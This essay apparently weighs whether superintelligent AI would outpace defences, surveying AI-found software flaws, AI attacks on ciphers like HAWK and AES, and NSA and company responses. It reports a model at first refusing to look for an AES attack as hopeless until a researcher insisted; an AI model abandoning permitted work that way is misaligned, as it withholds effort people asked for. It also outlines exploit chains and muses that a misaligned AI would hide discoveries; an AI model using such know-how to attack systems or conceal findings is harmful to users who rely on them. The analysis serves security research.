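Some verified code is close to everyday use. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes AI-assisted proofs for two cryptographic programs that are in test versions of Windows. The proofs show that the programs match their published standards, provided that Microsoft's models of some processor instructions are right. They don't show that the standards are secure. Castryck and Decru's attack would still have broken an implementation of SIKE that had been verified in this way.

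AI-written proofs now cover other parts of a computer system. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), an AI wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for part of a compiler. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified software for TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic. For *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), Hickey directed agents that went from application software to a chip design in five weeks. However, only 32% of the one-bit storage cells in the first design he submitted came from descriptions that a proof checker had approved. Hickey also notes that no checker can establish whether a specification is what people want, or whether a theorem means what its readers think.

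### When moving the attack is a gain

When a defence is proven secure, attackers target the assumptions behind the proof. Someone who can't break a one-time pad will go after the courier, and someone who can't find a flaw in seL4's verified code will look for one in the hardware. The one-time pad does refute the strong version of the objection to d/acc, if that objection is taken literally, because no intelligence can read a properly encrypted message without the key. But Alice wants to keep her plans secret, and the cipher protects them only in transit.

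Moving the attack to the assumptions helps if they are easier to check than what they replace. With seL4, reviewers can concentrate on the hardware and about 1,500 lines of low-level and start-up code instead of reading the whole kernel. The benefit is less obvious for xv6, because its main theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions and 21,000 lines describing the processor, together nearly four times the length of the kernel. But the processor description can be reused for other programs, so more people have a reason to find its mistakes.

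A proof is also more useful if an attacker would struggle to violate its assumptions. An AI without robots or accomplices can't easily tamper with a chip in a locked room, so a proof that leaves tampering as the only way in is useful against it. Timing leaks and Rowhammer are more worrying gaps, because an attacker may be able to exploit them just by running an ordinary program.

These defences add little security if an easier route is already open. A bank could run its accounts on a verified kernel and encrypt every message with a one-time pad, but if its help desk resets passwords for anyone who sounds convincing on the phone, a persuasive attacker can get in as easily as before.

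## Measuring whether AI finds new classes of software flaw or more of the familiar ones

Few programs have a proof like seL4's. For the rest, defenders look for the kinds of flaw they know about and hope that attackers know no others. The objection's second premise is that a superintelligence would find kinds that defenders don't know about. AI systems found thousands of flaws in ordinary software in 2026, so we can start to check whether they find new classes of flaw or just more of the familiar ones.

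The best-documented flaws that AI has found so far are of familiar kinds. People had missed some of them for decades, and some of the attacks combine many steps, but none clearly relies on a mechanism that was new to security researchers. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that AI can find new classes of flaw, because the people who run these searches mostly ask for familiar kinds and check the results with tools built to detect those kinds.

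### Four grades of novelty

| Grade | What is new | Example | Does a defence against the whole class still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance | One more flaw of a known class | Another photo viewer that doesn't check the length of a title | Yes |
| New chain | A way of combining flaws of known classes | One flaw reveals a password, and a second turns that user's account into full control | Yes, if it blocks a step the attacker needs |
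| New technique | A way of exploiting a known class | Disturbing many rows of memory at once, which beat chips sold as free of Rowhammer | Sometimes |
| New class | The underlying mechanism | Rowhammer itself | Only by luck |

Only a new class of flaw directly supports the second premise. A new technique gives it some support, because it can defeat a defence that engineers designed for a known class. The line between the two is blurry. Return-oriented programming could count as either, since attackers had been reusing existing code for a decade before Shacham's paper.

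A flaw can also be very hard to find without being novel. A missing check among millions of lines of code might go unnoticed for twenty years, yet any competent programmer would see the problem once shown the line.

### New flaws of known kinds

The largest documented set of findings is in the Linux kernel. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a run in which AI agents confirmed 948 kernel flaws and wrote a patch for each. All 948 let someone who can already run an ordinary program on a computer take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents also built a working exploit for every flaw, so these are not the false alarms that made many programmers distrust AI bug reports.

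Kernels have always had flaws of this sort, and mainly the number is new. In a 2025 test at Berkeley, AI systems found 17 new bugs across 188 software projects, according to NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*. OpenAI also lists "novel exploitation techniques" among its findings. A new way of turning a known kind of flaw into full control would count as a new technique, and would matter most if it got past protections the kernel's developers had added.

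Later that month, the security start-up Calif announced a flaw in Java, a language that most large companies use. An OpenAI model took an hour to find the flaw and two more to confirm a working exploit, which cost about $200 in total, according to 商傳媒's *花 200 美元與 3 小時 AI 代理挖出重大 Java 安全漏洞* (2026). A short string of letters could corrupt the memory of a server running Java and give an attacker control of it, according to Otto's *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (2026).

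This is a buffer overflow, which Java is supposed to prevent by managing memory automatically. But its developers had written part of one component in low-level code to make it faster, and Java's protection didn't cover that part. The flaw is a new instance of a familiar class, but it also shows that a defence against a whole class can have gaps where engineers made an exception. The security expert Kevin Beaumont played down the alarm and advised companies to install the patch promptly, as they would any other.

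Criminals are using AI to find flaws too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Several criminal groups planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them by warning the software's maker. The evidence for AI's involvement is circumstantial but fairly strong. For example, the exploit's code contains tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score.

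The flaw was in a popular tool for managing computers through a web page. Someone with a user's password could skip the second login check because the programmer had built in a mistaken assumption about what to trust. Ordinary scanners tend to miss such mistakes. Some feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and wait for it to crash, while others look for paths from an outsider's input to a dangerous operation. Here the program didn't crash, and it ran exactly as written. To notice the flaw, someone reading the code has to work out what the login rule was for and see that the assumption defeats it. Google's analysts think advanced AI models are good at this, though they still have trouble with the complicated permission rules in large companies' software.

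A careful human reviewer could always have found such a flaw, so this is also a new instance. But a company that tested its software only with scanners was relying on an unstated assumption that few attackers would take the time to read the code closely. AI can make that assumption false without discovering anything new about computers.

### New chains of familiar steps

In July 2026, Adam Kues of the company Searchlight Cyber had an OpenAI model look for a way into WordPress, a program that runs many of the world's websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that two flaws together let an anonymous visitor run code on a standard installation. The model began with an SQL injection, a type of flaw programmers have known about since the late 1990s, in which text from a visitor reaches the site's database as a command. It then worked out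 how to use its access to the database to take over an administrator's account, and then the server. According to CyberInsider, this took a little over ten hours and about $25 worth of a monthly subscription, and attackers later used the same route.

The two flaws that became public in October 2026 in PHP, a language used by roughly 70% of websites, were more serious. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif with finding one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the security company Wiz independently found both. Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Calif found its flaw in August and that the companies involved tried to keep the matter quiet until a patch was ready. Some site owners took their sites offline until they could install the patch.

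Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that the flaws had existed for decades and quotes Wiz's researchers as saying that exploiting them took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* instead describes a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers until researchers using AI turned it into working exploits in two weeks. If that is right, people already knew that something was wrong, and AI mainly contributed the chain of steps needed to exploit it.

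Defenders often postpone fixing a flaw if it looks harmless by itself or would take many difficult steps to exploit. The PHP case makes postponing fixes riskier. A long chain gives an attacker more chances to fail, but an attacker with a copy of the software can make most of those failed attempts in private.

### Findings that nobody outside can grade

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview may have found more flaws than any other system. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it said the model had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser (VulnCheck, 2026). Epoch AI cites a later Anthropic figure of over 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced alongside the model.

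Finders usually keep a flaw secret until its developers have fixed it, so outsiders can't yet tell how novel most of the flaws found by AI are. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* counted 60 to 65 public flaws officially credited to AI and more than 3,200 still awaiting disclosure, about 50 times as many. The undisclosed flaws could include a new class. Its finders would have good reason to keep it secret longer than an ordinary flaw, because it would probably affect many products at once. The teams that discovered Spectre and Meltdown, for example, kept them secret for about half a year.

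None of the documented cases concerns the physical behaviour of a chip, so they are weak evidence of what AI might find in hardware. Researchers have discovered several classes of attack there, including power analysis, Rowhammer and Spectre. An AI can read the entire Linux kernel as text, but to discover Rowhammer it would probably have needed to experiment on real memory chips.

AI has contributed to one new class of flaw by becoming a target. In prompt injection, which people discovered in 2022, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that over 1,500 flaws in AI-related software became public in the first eight months of 2026, about half of them in programs that coordinate AI agents. Many of these are ordinary programming mistakes, but attackers can use prompt injection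 to reach some of them.

### Comparing AI-found flaws with the rest

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was changing the types of vulnerability that people discover as well as the pace of discovery. The group took flaws disclosed or exploited between January 2025 and August 2026 and compared those that AI had probably found with the rest. The table gives the results reported in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), with the last row calculated from the two above it. Remote code execution means that an attacker can run programs of their choice on someone else's computer over a network.

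| | Probably AI-found | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Google rates low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Google rates medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Everything above medium | About 3% | About 3% |

AI-found flaws are more serious on average, almost entirely because fewer are low risk and more are medium risk. The share in the top categories is about the same.

The comparison doesn't show that AI is better than people at finding serious flaws. Suppose half of all flaws in programs that accept messages from the internet allow remote code execution, whoever finds them. If researchers point AI only at such programs, half of the flaws it finds will allow remote code execution. Google's analysts think this selection probably explains much of the difference, because researchers tend to aim their AI agents at critical systems. Public records also miss many AI-found flaws, because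 they have no standard label for AI's involvement and companies that run software on their own servers often fix flaws without reporting them.

These figures also cannot distinguish a new class of flaw from a familiar one, because remote code execution is what an attacker gains, and many different mechanisms lead to it.

Sorting flaws by mechanism comes closer to answering the question. Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, compared 186 AI-found flaws with all 40,323 published so far that year. Memory corruption accounted for 50–58% of the AI-found flaws, compared with about 19% of all flaws. Injection flaws, such as the one in WordPress, made up about 4% of the AI-found flaws and 20–23% of all flaws. The ranges reflect two slightly different sets of figures in the article. Verma, who works for a security company, concludes that AI isn't simply doing human researchers'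 work faster.

That may be true, but the choice of target could also explain this difference. Mythos and similar projects have searched operating systems and browsers, most of which are written in languages such as C, where memory corruption is common. Even if AI does find a different mix of familiar classes, that would not show that it finds new ones.

### Whether weaker models can find the same flaws

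If only the most advanced AI could grasp the idea behind a flaw, weaker models should struggle to recognise it even when shown the flawed code. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test. The researchers work for or with AISLE, a company whose AI system had found 287 published flaws by July 2026. Many were in programs such as OpenSSL and curl, which people and conventional tools had checked for years. The researchers tested whether ten small or inexpensive models could find 95 of these flaws again.

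Each model received the vulnerable version of the software and a list of one to seven files to examine, but no description of the flaw. It made four attempts with a short AI-written briefing about the code and four without. That came to 95 × 10 × 2 × 4 = 7,600 runs. A larger model then judged the answers, and an answer counted only if it identified the same piece of code, cause, conditions for an attack and consequences as the actual flaw.

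The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, rediscovered 65 of the 95 flaws over four attempts. Six of the ten models found at least 50, and the weakest found 38. Together, the models found 85. The programming language made a large difference, as the results with the briefing show.

| Language | Flaws | Typical model found | Best model found | No model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
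| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

Simecek and colleagues suspect that C was harder because the evidence for a flaw is often spread over many parts of a program, including files the model wasn't given. In JavaScript and PHP, it is usually in one place. The flaws that every model missed included subtle mistakes of a familiar kind, in how curl checks websites' certificates. All 95 flaws fit under 39 existing catalogue labels, of which website scripting attacks and SQL injection were the most common.

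These results suggest that weaker models could understand most of the flaws AISLE found. The list of files typically narrowed the search to about 900 lines, though, so the test shows that weaker models can recognise such flaws, which is easier than finding them in a whole program. The models might also have seen descriptions of the flaws in training, since all 95 were public. AISLE's own staff chose the flaws and ran the test, although they have published the data for others to check.

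We would learn more from the same test if it used flaws found by a model much further ahead of the others. Simecek and colleagues cite an earlier, much smaller trial in which small open models reproduced much of the published analysis of several flaws that leading models had found, once someone had isolated the relevant code. If weaker models start to fail at this even when given the relevant code, that would be an early sign of the strong form of uncontainability.

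### Why a new class might go unnoticed

People usually tell an AI what to look for. Google's May report quotes hackers who asked for flaws that would let them run code on a router without logging in. Other attackers tried giving a model a library of more than 85,000 flaws that a Chinese website had collected between 2010 and 2016. The library helps the model search as an experienced person would, which probably makes it better at finding the kinds of flaw such people already look for.

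Searchlight Cyber explains that the WordPress prompt asked for a route that would work on a typical installation because models sometimes "cheat" by choosing unlikely settings or inventing conditions that an attacker couldn't bring about. The instruction was sensible for that purpose and left the method open, but it could also discourage a model from reporting something truly strange. In 2010, for example, a correct report that reading one part of memory could change the memory next to it would have looked like an invented condition.

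Automatic checks narrow the search further. Testers often confirm a flaw by running the program with a detector that stops it when it writes outside its own memory. Such a detector would miss Rowhammer, because the attacking program never writes outside its own memory. The judge in *HoF-Bench* had a similar limitation, since it gave credit only for the 95 known flaws. The researchers left all other reports unverified, so a new kind of attack among them would have received no credit.

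Cataloguing can then hide any new classes of flaw that remain. Public records put each flaw under an existing label, so an unfamiliar flaw gets the closest match. The main catalogue of software weaknesses added dedicated labels for attacks like Spectre only in 2024, six years after their disclosure. A count of labels in 2018 would have included Spectre as an ordinary information leak.

There has also been very little time for a new class to appear. The seven computing cases in the historical record were a little over five years apart on average. At that rate, the chance of no new class in the eight months since Anthropic announced Mythos is about 88%. If AI had made new classes appear ten times as often, the chance would still be about 29%. So even if AI systems have found no new class since April, that would be only weak evidence that they can't find new classes as fast as people do.

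But the longer nobody announces a new class of flaw, the stronger the evidence will be that Mythos didn't find one. Security companies like publicity, and any of them would want credit for discovering the next Spectre. If most of Mythos's findings become public over the next few years and all of those belong to familiar classes, it will be harder to argue that a new class was hidden among the rest.

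People could also run searches that are more likely to reveal new classes of flaw. They could tell an AI what a system must never do, let it try anything on real hardware to make that happen, and have experts describe each success before labelling it. A Berkeley group already keeps a daily count of AI-found flaws by class. A growing number that don't fit any class well would be one sign that AI is finding new kinds.

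### When familiar flaws are enough

An attacker who can get in through an ordinary flaw doesn't need a new class of flaw. The search that found the Java flaw cost $200, which would fit within the $1,000 budget RAND assigns to a hobbyist. But that figure leaves out the researchers' time, and some of the strongest hacking models are not available to everyone.

More disclosed flaws don't necessarily lead to more break-ins, because attackers use few of them. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attackers use only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. Flaws found by AI may be no more likely to be used. The Next Web reports a count in which attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate. Verma found that attackers had used AI-found flaws four times as often as others, but that result depends on four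 cases.

Exploitation may be rare partly because human attackers can work on only a few flaws at a time and focus on the most profitable ones. A misaligned AI with thousands of copies could try to exploit many more.

Familiar flaws also give an advantage to whichever side has the stronger model. Suppose a defender had used the weakest model in *HoF-Bench* and fixed all 38 flaws it found when given the briefing. An attacker with the best model would find 65, so at least 27 of those would still be unfixed. OpenAI also reports from its Linux work that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. A superintelligence might therefore defeat a well-tested system just by noticing ordinary mistakes that every available tool had missed.

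Defenders can do more about familiar classes of flaw than about unknown ones. A suitable language or a proof can rule out most memory corruption at once, provided that programmers don't make exceptions as they did in Java. The login flaw that the criminals found is harder to prevent because the program followed its instructions correctly. A proof would have exposed the mistake only if someone had first written down who should be able to log in, without including the mistaken exception.

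## Checking the mathematics that encryption rests on

Even a verified program can't protect encrypted data if the mathematics behind its cipher is weak. Correcting the code doesn't fix this, so users have to replace the cipher. In 2026, AI systems began to find such weaknesses as well as mistakes in code.

### A record of failed attacks

The one-time pad has been proven unbreakable, but the ciphers in daily use have not. Cryptographers publish a design, other cryptographers try to break it, and people trust it more the longer the attempts fail. RSA, for example, protects much of the web. Its public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who recovers the primes can read the messages. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but recovering the two primes from 3,233 takes some trial and error. When the number is hundreds of digits long, no published method for ordinary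 computers finishes in a useful time. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that people have studied factoring for about 350 years. Their failure to find a shortcut does not show that a superintelligent adversary would also fail.

For many encryption systems, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently (Hurst, 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*). But how hard that problem is remains an open question.

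Cryptography is the clearest test of the objection to d/acc. Experts trust a cipher because capable people have failed to break it, which is the kind of evidence that is weak according to the objection. When an office network survives for ten years, its attackers may have lacked access, money or nerve. But anyone can download the full description of a cipher and attack its mathematics in private, so the main things an attacker can lack are ideas and computing power. Cryptographers also measure the least effort needed to break a cipher by any route, usually as a power of two, which lets them compare the figures from year to year. 2⁶⁴ steps is about 18 billion billion, and adding one to the exponent doubles the work.

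In September 2026, Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might break the unproved assumptions behind public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. By then, AI had weakened one proposed public-key scheme.

### A symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years and two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

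HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions. It publishes a scrambled description of a lattice and keeps secret the information needed to unscramble it. Mythos's attack uses a symmetry, a way of moving a lattice so that it lands exactly on itself, as graph paper does after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry could exploit it. They hadn't settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find efficiently, and Mythos found one.

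Symmetry reduces how much an attacker has to guess. A thief facing a ten-digit code has 10 billion possibilities to try. If the thief learns that the code reads the same backwards, the first five digits determine the rest, and only 100,000 possibilities remain. Halving the number of unknown digits cuts the number of possibilities by a factor of 100,000.

For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to find the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the running time as about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. If each step took equally long, 2⁶⁴ steps would have taken the same server about 28,000 years.

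Larger versions of HAWK are weaker than people thought but still impractical to attack. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the intended security, but the scheme would lose the compactness that made it attractive. Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything yet, and *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers have withdrawn it from the competition.

On the scale used for software flaws, this is a new technique rather than a new class of attack, since researchers already knew that a symmetry of this kind would be dangerous. Defenders should worry about how little expertise it took to complete the attack. The person running the experiment had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. The search also nearly missed the idea, because one copy of the model dismissed it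 as unworkable before a second found a way to use it.

### Attacks on shortened ciphers

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher for data such as files and web traffic, where both sides already share a key. It scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the version with a 128-bit key has ten. Since nobody can break all ten, researchers attack shortened versions to gauge the safety margin.

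The best attacks on seven rounds of the cipher work from both ends towards the middle, using a huge table of stored results. One stage of the previous attack had to try 256 values and look each one up. Mythos found a way to calculate a fingerprint that is the same whichever of the 256 values is right, so one lookup is enough. People who solve anagrams use a similar trick. To find anagrams of TAPS, they can sort its letters into APST and look that up once in a list of words indexed by their sorted letters, instead of looking up all 24 arrangements in a dictionary.

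Calculating the fingerprint takes extra work, but Mythos found other ways to reduce the work, and the whole attack became 200 to 800 times faster, depending on the measure. It is still hopeless in practice because the attacker must first persuade the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages that the attacker chooses, which would take over a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. The full ten-round version of AES remains unbroken.

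The improvement is larger for LEA, a cipher for small devices with little power. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages (about a billion) and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic describes this finding as preliminary, but its researchers can test it by choosing a random key and checking that the attack recovers it.

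| Target | Best attack before | Mythos's attack | Full cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (smallest size) | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps | Larger sizes weaker but still impractical to attack |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 200–800 times faster, same messages | Not affected |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ message pairs, 2⁸⁶ work | Under 2³⁰ messages, under an hour | Not affected |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2⁷⁰ message pairs, 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical | Not affected |

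The model almost didn't find the AES attack, because at first it refused to look for one. It wrote that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its type. A researcher replied that models tend to treat the problem as impossible and so don't try, and the model then revised its own working instructions to search for new ideas. When it later tried to switch to another cipher, the researcher had to insist that it stay with AES. It found the key idea three days after the last reminder.

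The model presumably learned its pessimism from people. If a cipher's reputation discourages attackers, it stays unbroken partly because fewer of them try, which then strengthens its reputation. An AI's failure to break something can be equally uninformative if the AI gave up early.

Mythos developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check, since anyone can run the code and see whether it produces a key. Real attackers can usually test an attack this way too, so they don't need to understand why it works or convince a reviewer.

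### How much a false assumption costs

A hardness assumption can turn out to be false without giving an attacker much help. Suppose theorists believe that no method can solve some problem about a list of *n* numbers in fewer than roughly *n*² steps, and an AI then finds one that takes *n* to the power 1.999. For a list of a million numbers, the new method would save just over 1% of the steps, even if it had no overhead. It would halve the work only if the list had at least about 10³⁰¹ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

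Users of a cipher should therefore ask how much the computation needed to break it has fallen, as well as whether its hardness assumption is still believable. In the example, the assumption is false but this has almost no practical effect, whereas the assumption behind SIKE failed so badly that a laptop could break the cipher. Nobody could have predicted from SIKE's clean record how much security it would lose.

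### The lattices behind the new standards

A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves, so NIST issued replacements in 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. Both are post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by quantum ones. Both also rely on lattices, as HAWK does, but the attack on HAWK doesn't carry over to them.

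Some lattices are structured, meaning that a repeating algebraic pattern lets a short description stand for a large grid. This makes the cipher faster and the keys smaller. The new standards use structured lattices, on the assumption that the pattern gives an attacker no useful help. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers showing that the pattern does help an attacker with a quantum computer once the lattice is large enough.

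The result concerns how quickly the work of an attack grows with the size of the lattice. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a lattice of size *n*, going from size 256 to size 512 multiplies the work by 2²⁵⁶. If it instead takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps, the same change increases the work only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps. The work for Anthropic's attack grows at roughly this slower rate, but these simplified figures leave out enormous overheads.

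With those overheads, the attack is useless against the actual standards. Outside cryptographers briefed by Anthropic estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, much more than older attacks require. The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA use more blocks of the same size instead of larger blocks, and the new attack gets much slower as the number of blocks grows. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises users of the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while hurriedly changing ciphers is a greater risk.

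Theorists have more reason for concern. The CIRG group expects the attack to improve soon, though not necessarily in a way that threatens real systems. It also mentions that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, separately led to slightly better attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), Bernstein recalls an earlier problem with structured lattices, when a celebrated 2009 encryption system, in its standard structured form, turned out to be open to an efficient quantum attack.

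Major claims about lattices have also proved wrong. A paper in April 2024 presented an efficient quantum attack on a central lattice problem, but two readers found a fatal error within days. Bruce Schneier reported this in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024). Before the error was found, he had said that lattices had not been analysed enough for anyone to be confident in them.

Lattice ciphers have now had more scrutiny, and some of the results are encouraging. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice cipher, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that they are secure.

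### What the companies and governments have stated

On 2 December, the NSA urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies US national security systems to immediately speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. In its press release, the NSA explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement the same day that the advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, also called for the migration.

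Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the ciphers have. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected and that the public faces no immediate threat. They plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to move critical systems sooner.

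Otto's article links the NSA's call to the lattice papers, but the companies say the two are unrelated. This matters because the published papers slightly reduce confidence in the new standards, while the secret findings are a reason to adopt those standards faster.

In a statement dated 3 December, NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement seems to refer only to the published lattice research. For now, outsiders must rely mainly on the companies' assurance that the secret weaknesses do not affect those standards.

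### What people have inferred or heard

No official statement identifies the weakened ciphers. The best-known guess is from Valsorda (2026), who concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which are very common on the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum computing.

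His main clue is a list of algorithms that the NSA wants operators to look for. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes the list, which includes elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Hurst trusts Valsorda's judgement but is less sure on this point. Earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so the agency might have written the same list without any new attack.

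According to Soghoian, Schneier has since said that a reliable source told him P-256, a standard 256-bit elliptic curve, was broken. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, went further and told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that Prince soon retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Bellovin, by contrast, suspects that AI has made no progress on factoring long RSA keys, because the NSA still accepts RSA.

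VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. This need not contradict Schneier's source, because cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack takes clearly less computation than it should. The best published attacks on P-256 take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A hypothetical attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a break, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to carry it out.

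VandeHei also reports that the government asked the companies to pause this line of research, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Soghoian cites a later Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the work down. The companies' joint statement mentions restricted access and tighter safeguards, but no pause.

If Valsorda is right, 256-bit elliptic curves failed much earlier than their long record made likely. It would still be unclear how novel the attack was. An attack based on a new mathematical idea that no cryptographer had come near would be the strongest evidence so far for the objection's second premise, that a superintelligence would find classes of attack that people don't know about. A better combination of known methods, as with HAWK, would be weaker evidence.

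### Why some ciphers are more exposed

AES has little regular structure for an attacker to exploit, because its designers could mix up the data in any way that was quick to compute. If an attack gets close, designers can add rounds. A public-key cipher, by contrast, needs a problem that is easy in one direction and hard to reverse without the private key. People have found only a handful of suitable problems so far, and the regularity that makes them work may also help an attacker. For example, HAWK had an unexploited symmetry, SIKE published extra information, and structured lattices have a repeating pattern.

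A superintelligence would therefore be more likely to break the methods that strangers use to agree on a key than to break AES. Breaking those methods would still expose web users, whose AES keys usually come from one of them. An organisation that can deliver keys by hand could avoid public-key ciphers, but it would have to trust the couriers. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break all of them, and making each one easy to replace.

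*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) rejects the idea that the foundations of digital security are crumbling. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped to found modern cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, welcomes AI as a new way to test ciphers and perhaps to discover fundamental limits on what breaking them requires. She thinks confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny and to change when someone finds a problem. She favours careful disclosure of dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories.

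Her argument is persuasive for research by people who report what they find. HAWK's designers learned of the attack in June, a month before the public did, and the government learned of the more serious weaknesses before any known attacker used them. A misaligned AI that made the same discoveries would have good reason to keep them secret, and users would go on trusting the cipher.

Defenders were also lucky to have replacements ready. NIST had spent years preparing new standards because of quantum computers, and those standards happen to rest on different mathematics from the ciphers that AI has now weakened. But they can't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded and can read once an attack becomes affordable. A sudden fall in the cost of an attack could bring that date forward by decades. Bellovin notes that this matters greatly to the NSA, which wants to keep some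 secrets for 75 years or more, but hardly at all to someone worried about their old shopping history.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA have now withstood at least some scrutiny by AI systems that can find real weaknesses elsewhere. Valsorda finds this reassuring because the AI companies are evidently attacking the new standards, and the best result they have published is purely theoretical. How reassuring this should be depends on how hard the companies tried, especially since Mythos once stopped working on AES before it had properly begun. CIRG has asked the companies to publish which systems resisted attack, what they tried and how much effort they put into each.

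## Comparing the attacker's speed and numbers with the defender's response time

A flaw does no harm if defenders repair it before anyone uses it. The objection's fourth premise is that defenders facing a superintelligence would not repair flaws in time. We can judge whether this is true of a particular defence by comparing how long each side takes. The attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and strike, while the defender has to notice the flaw or the attack, understand it, make a repair and install it everywhere.

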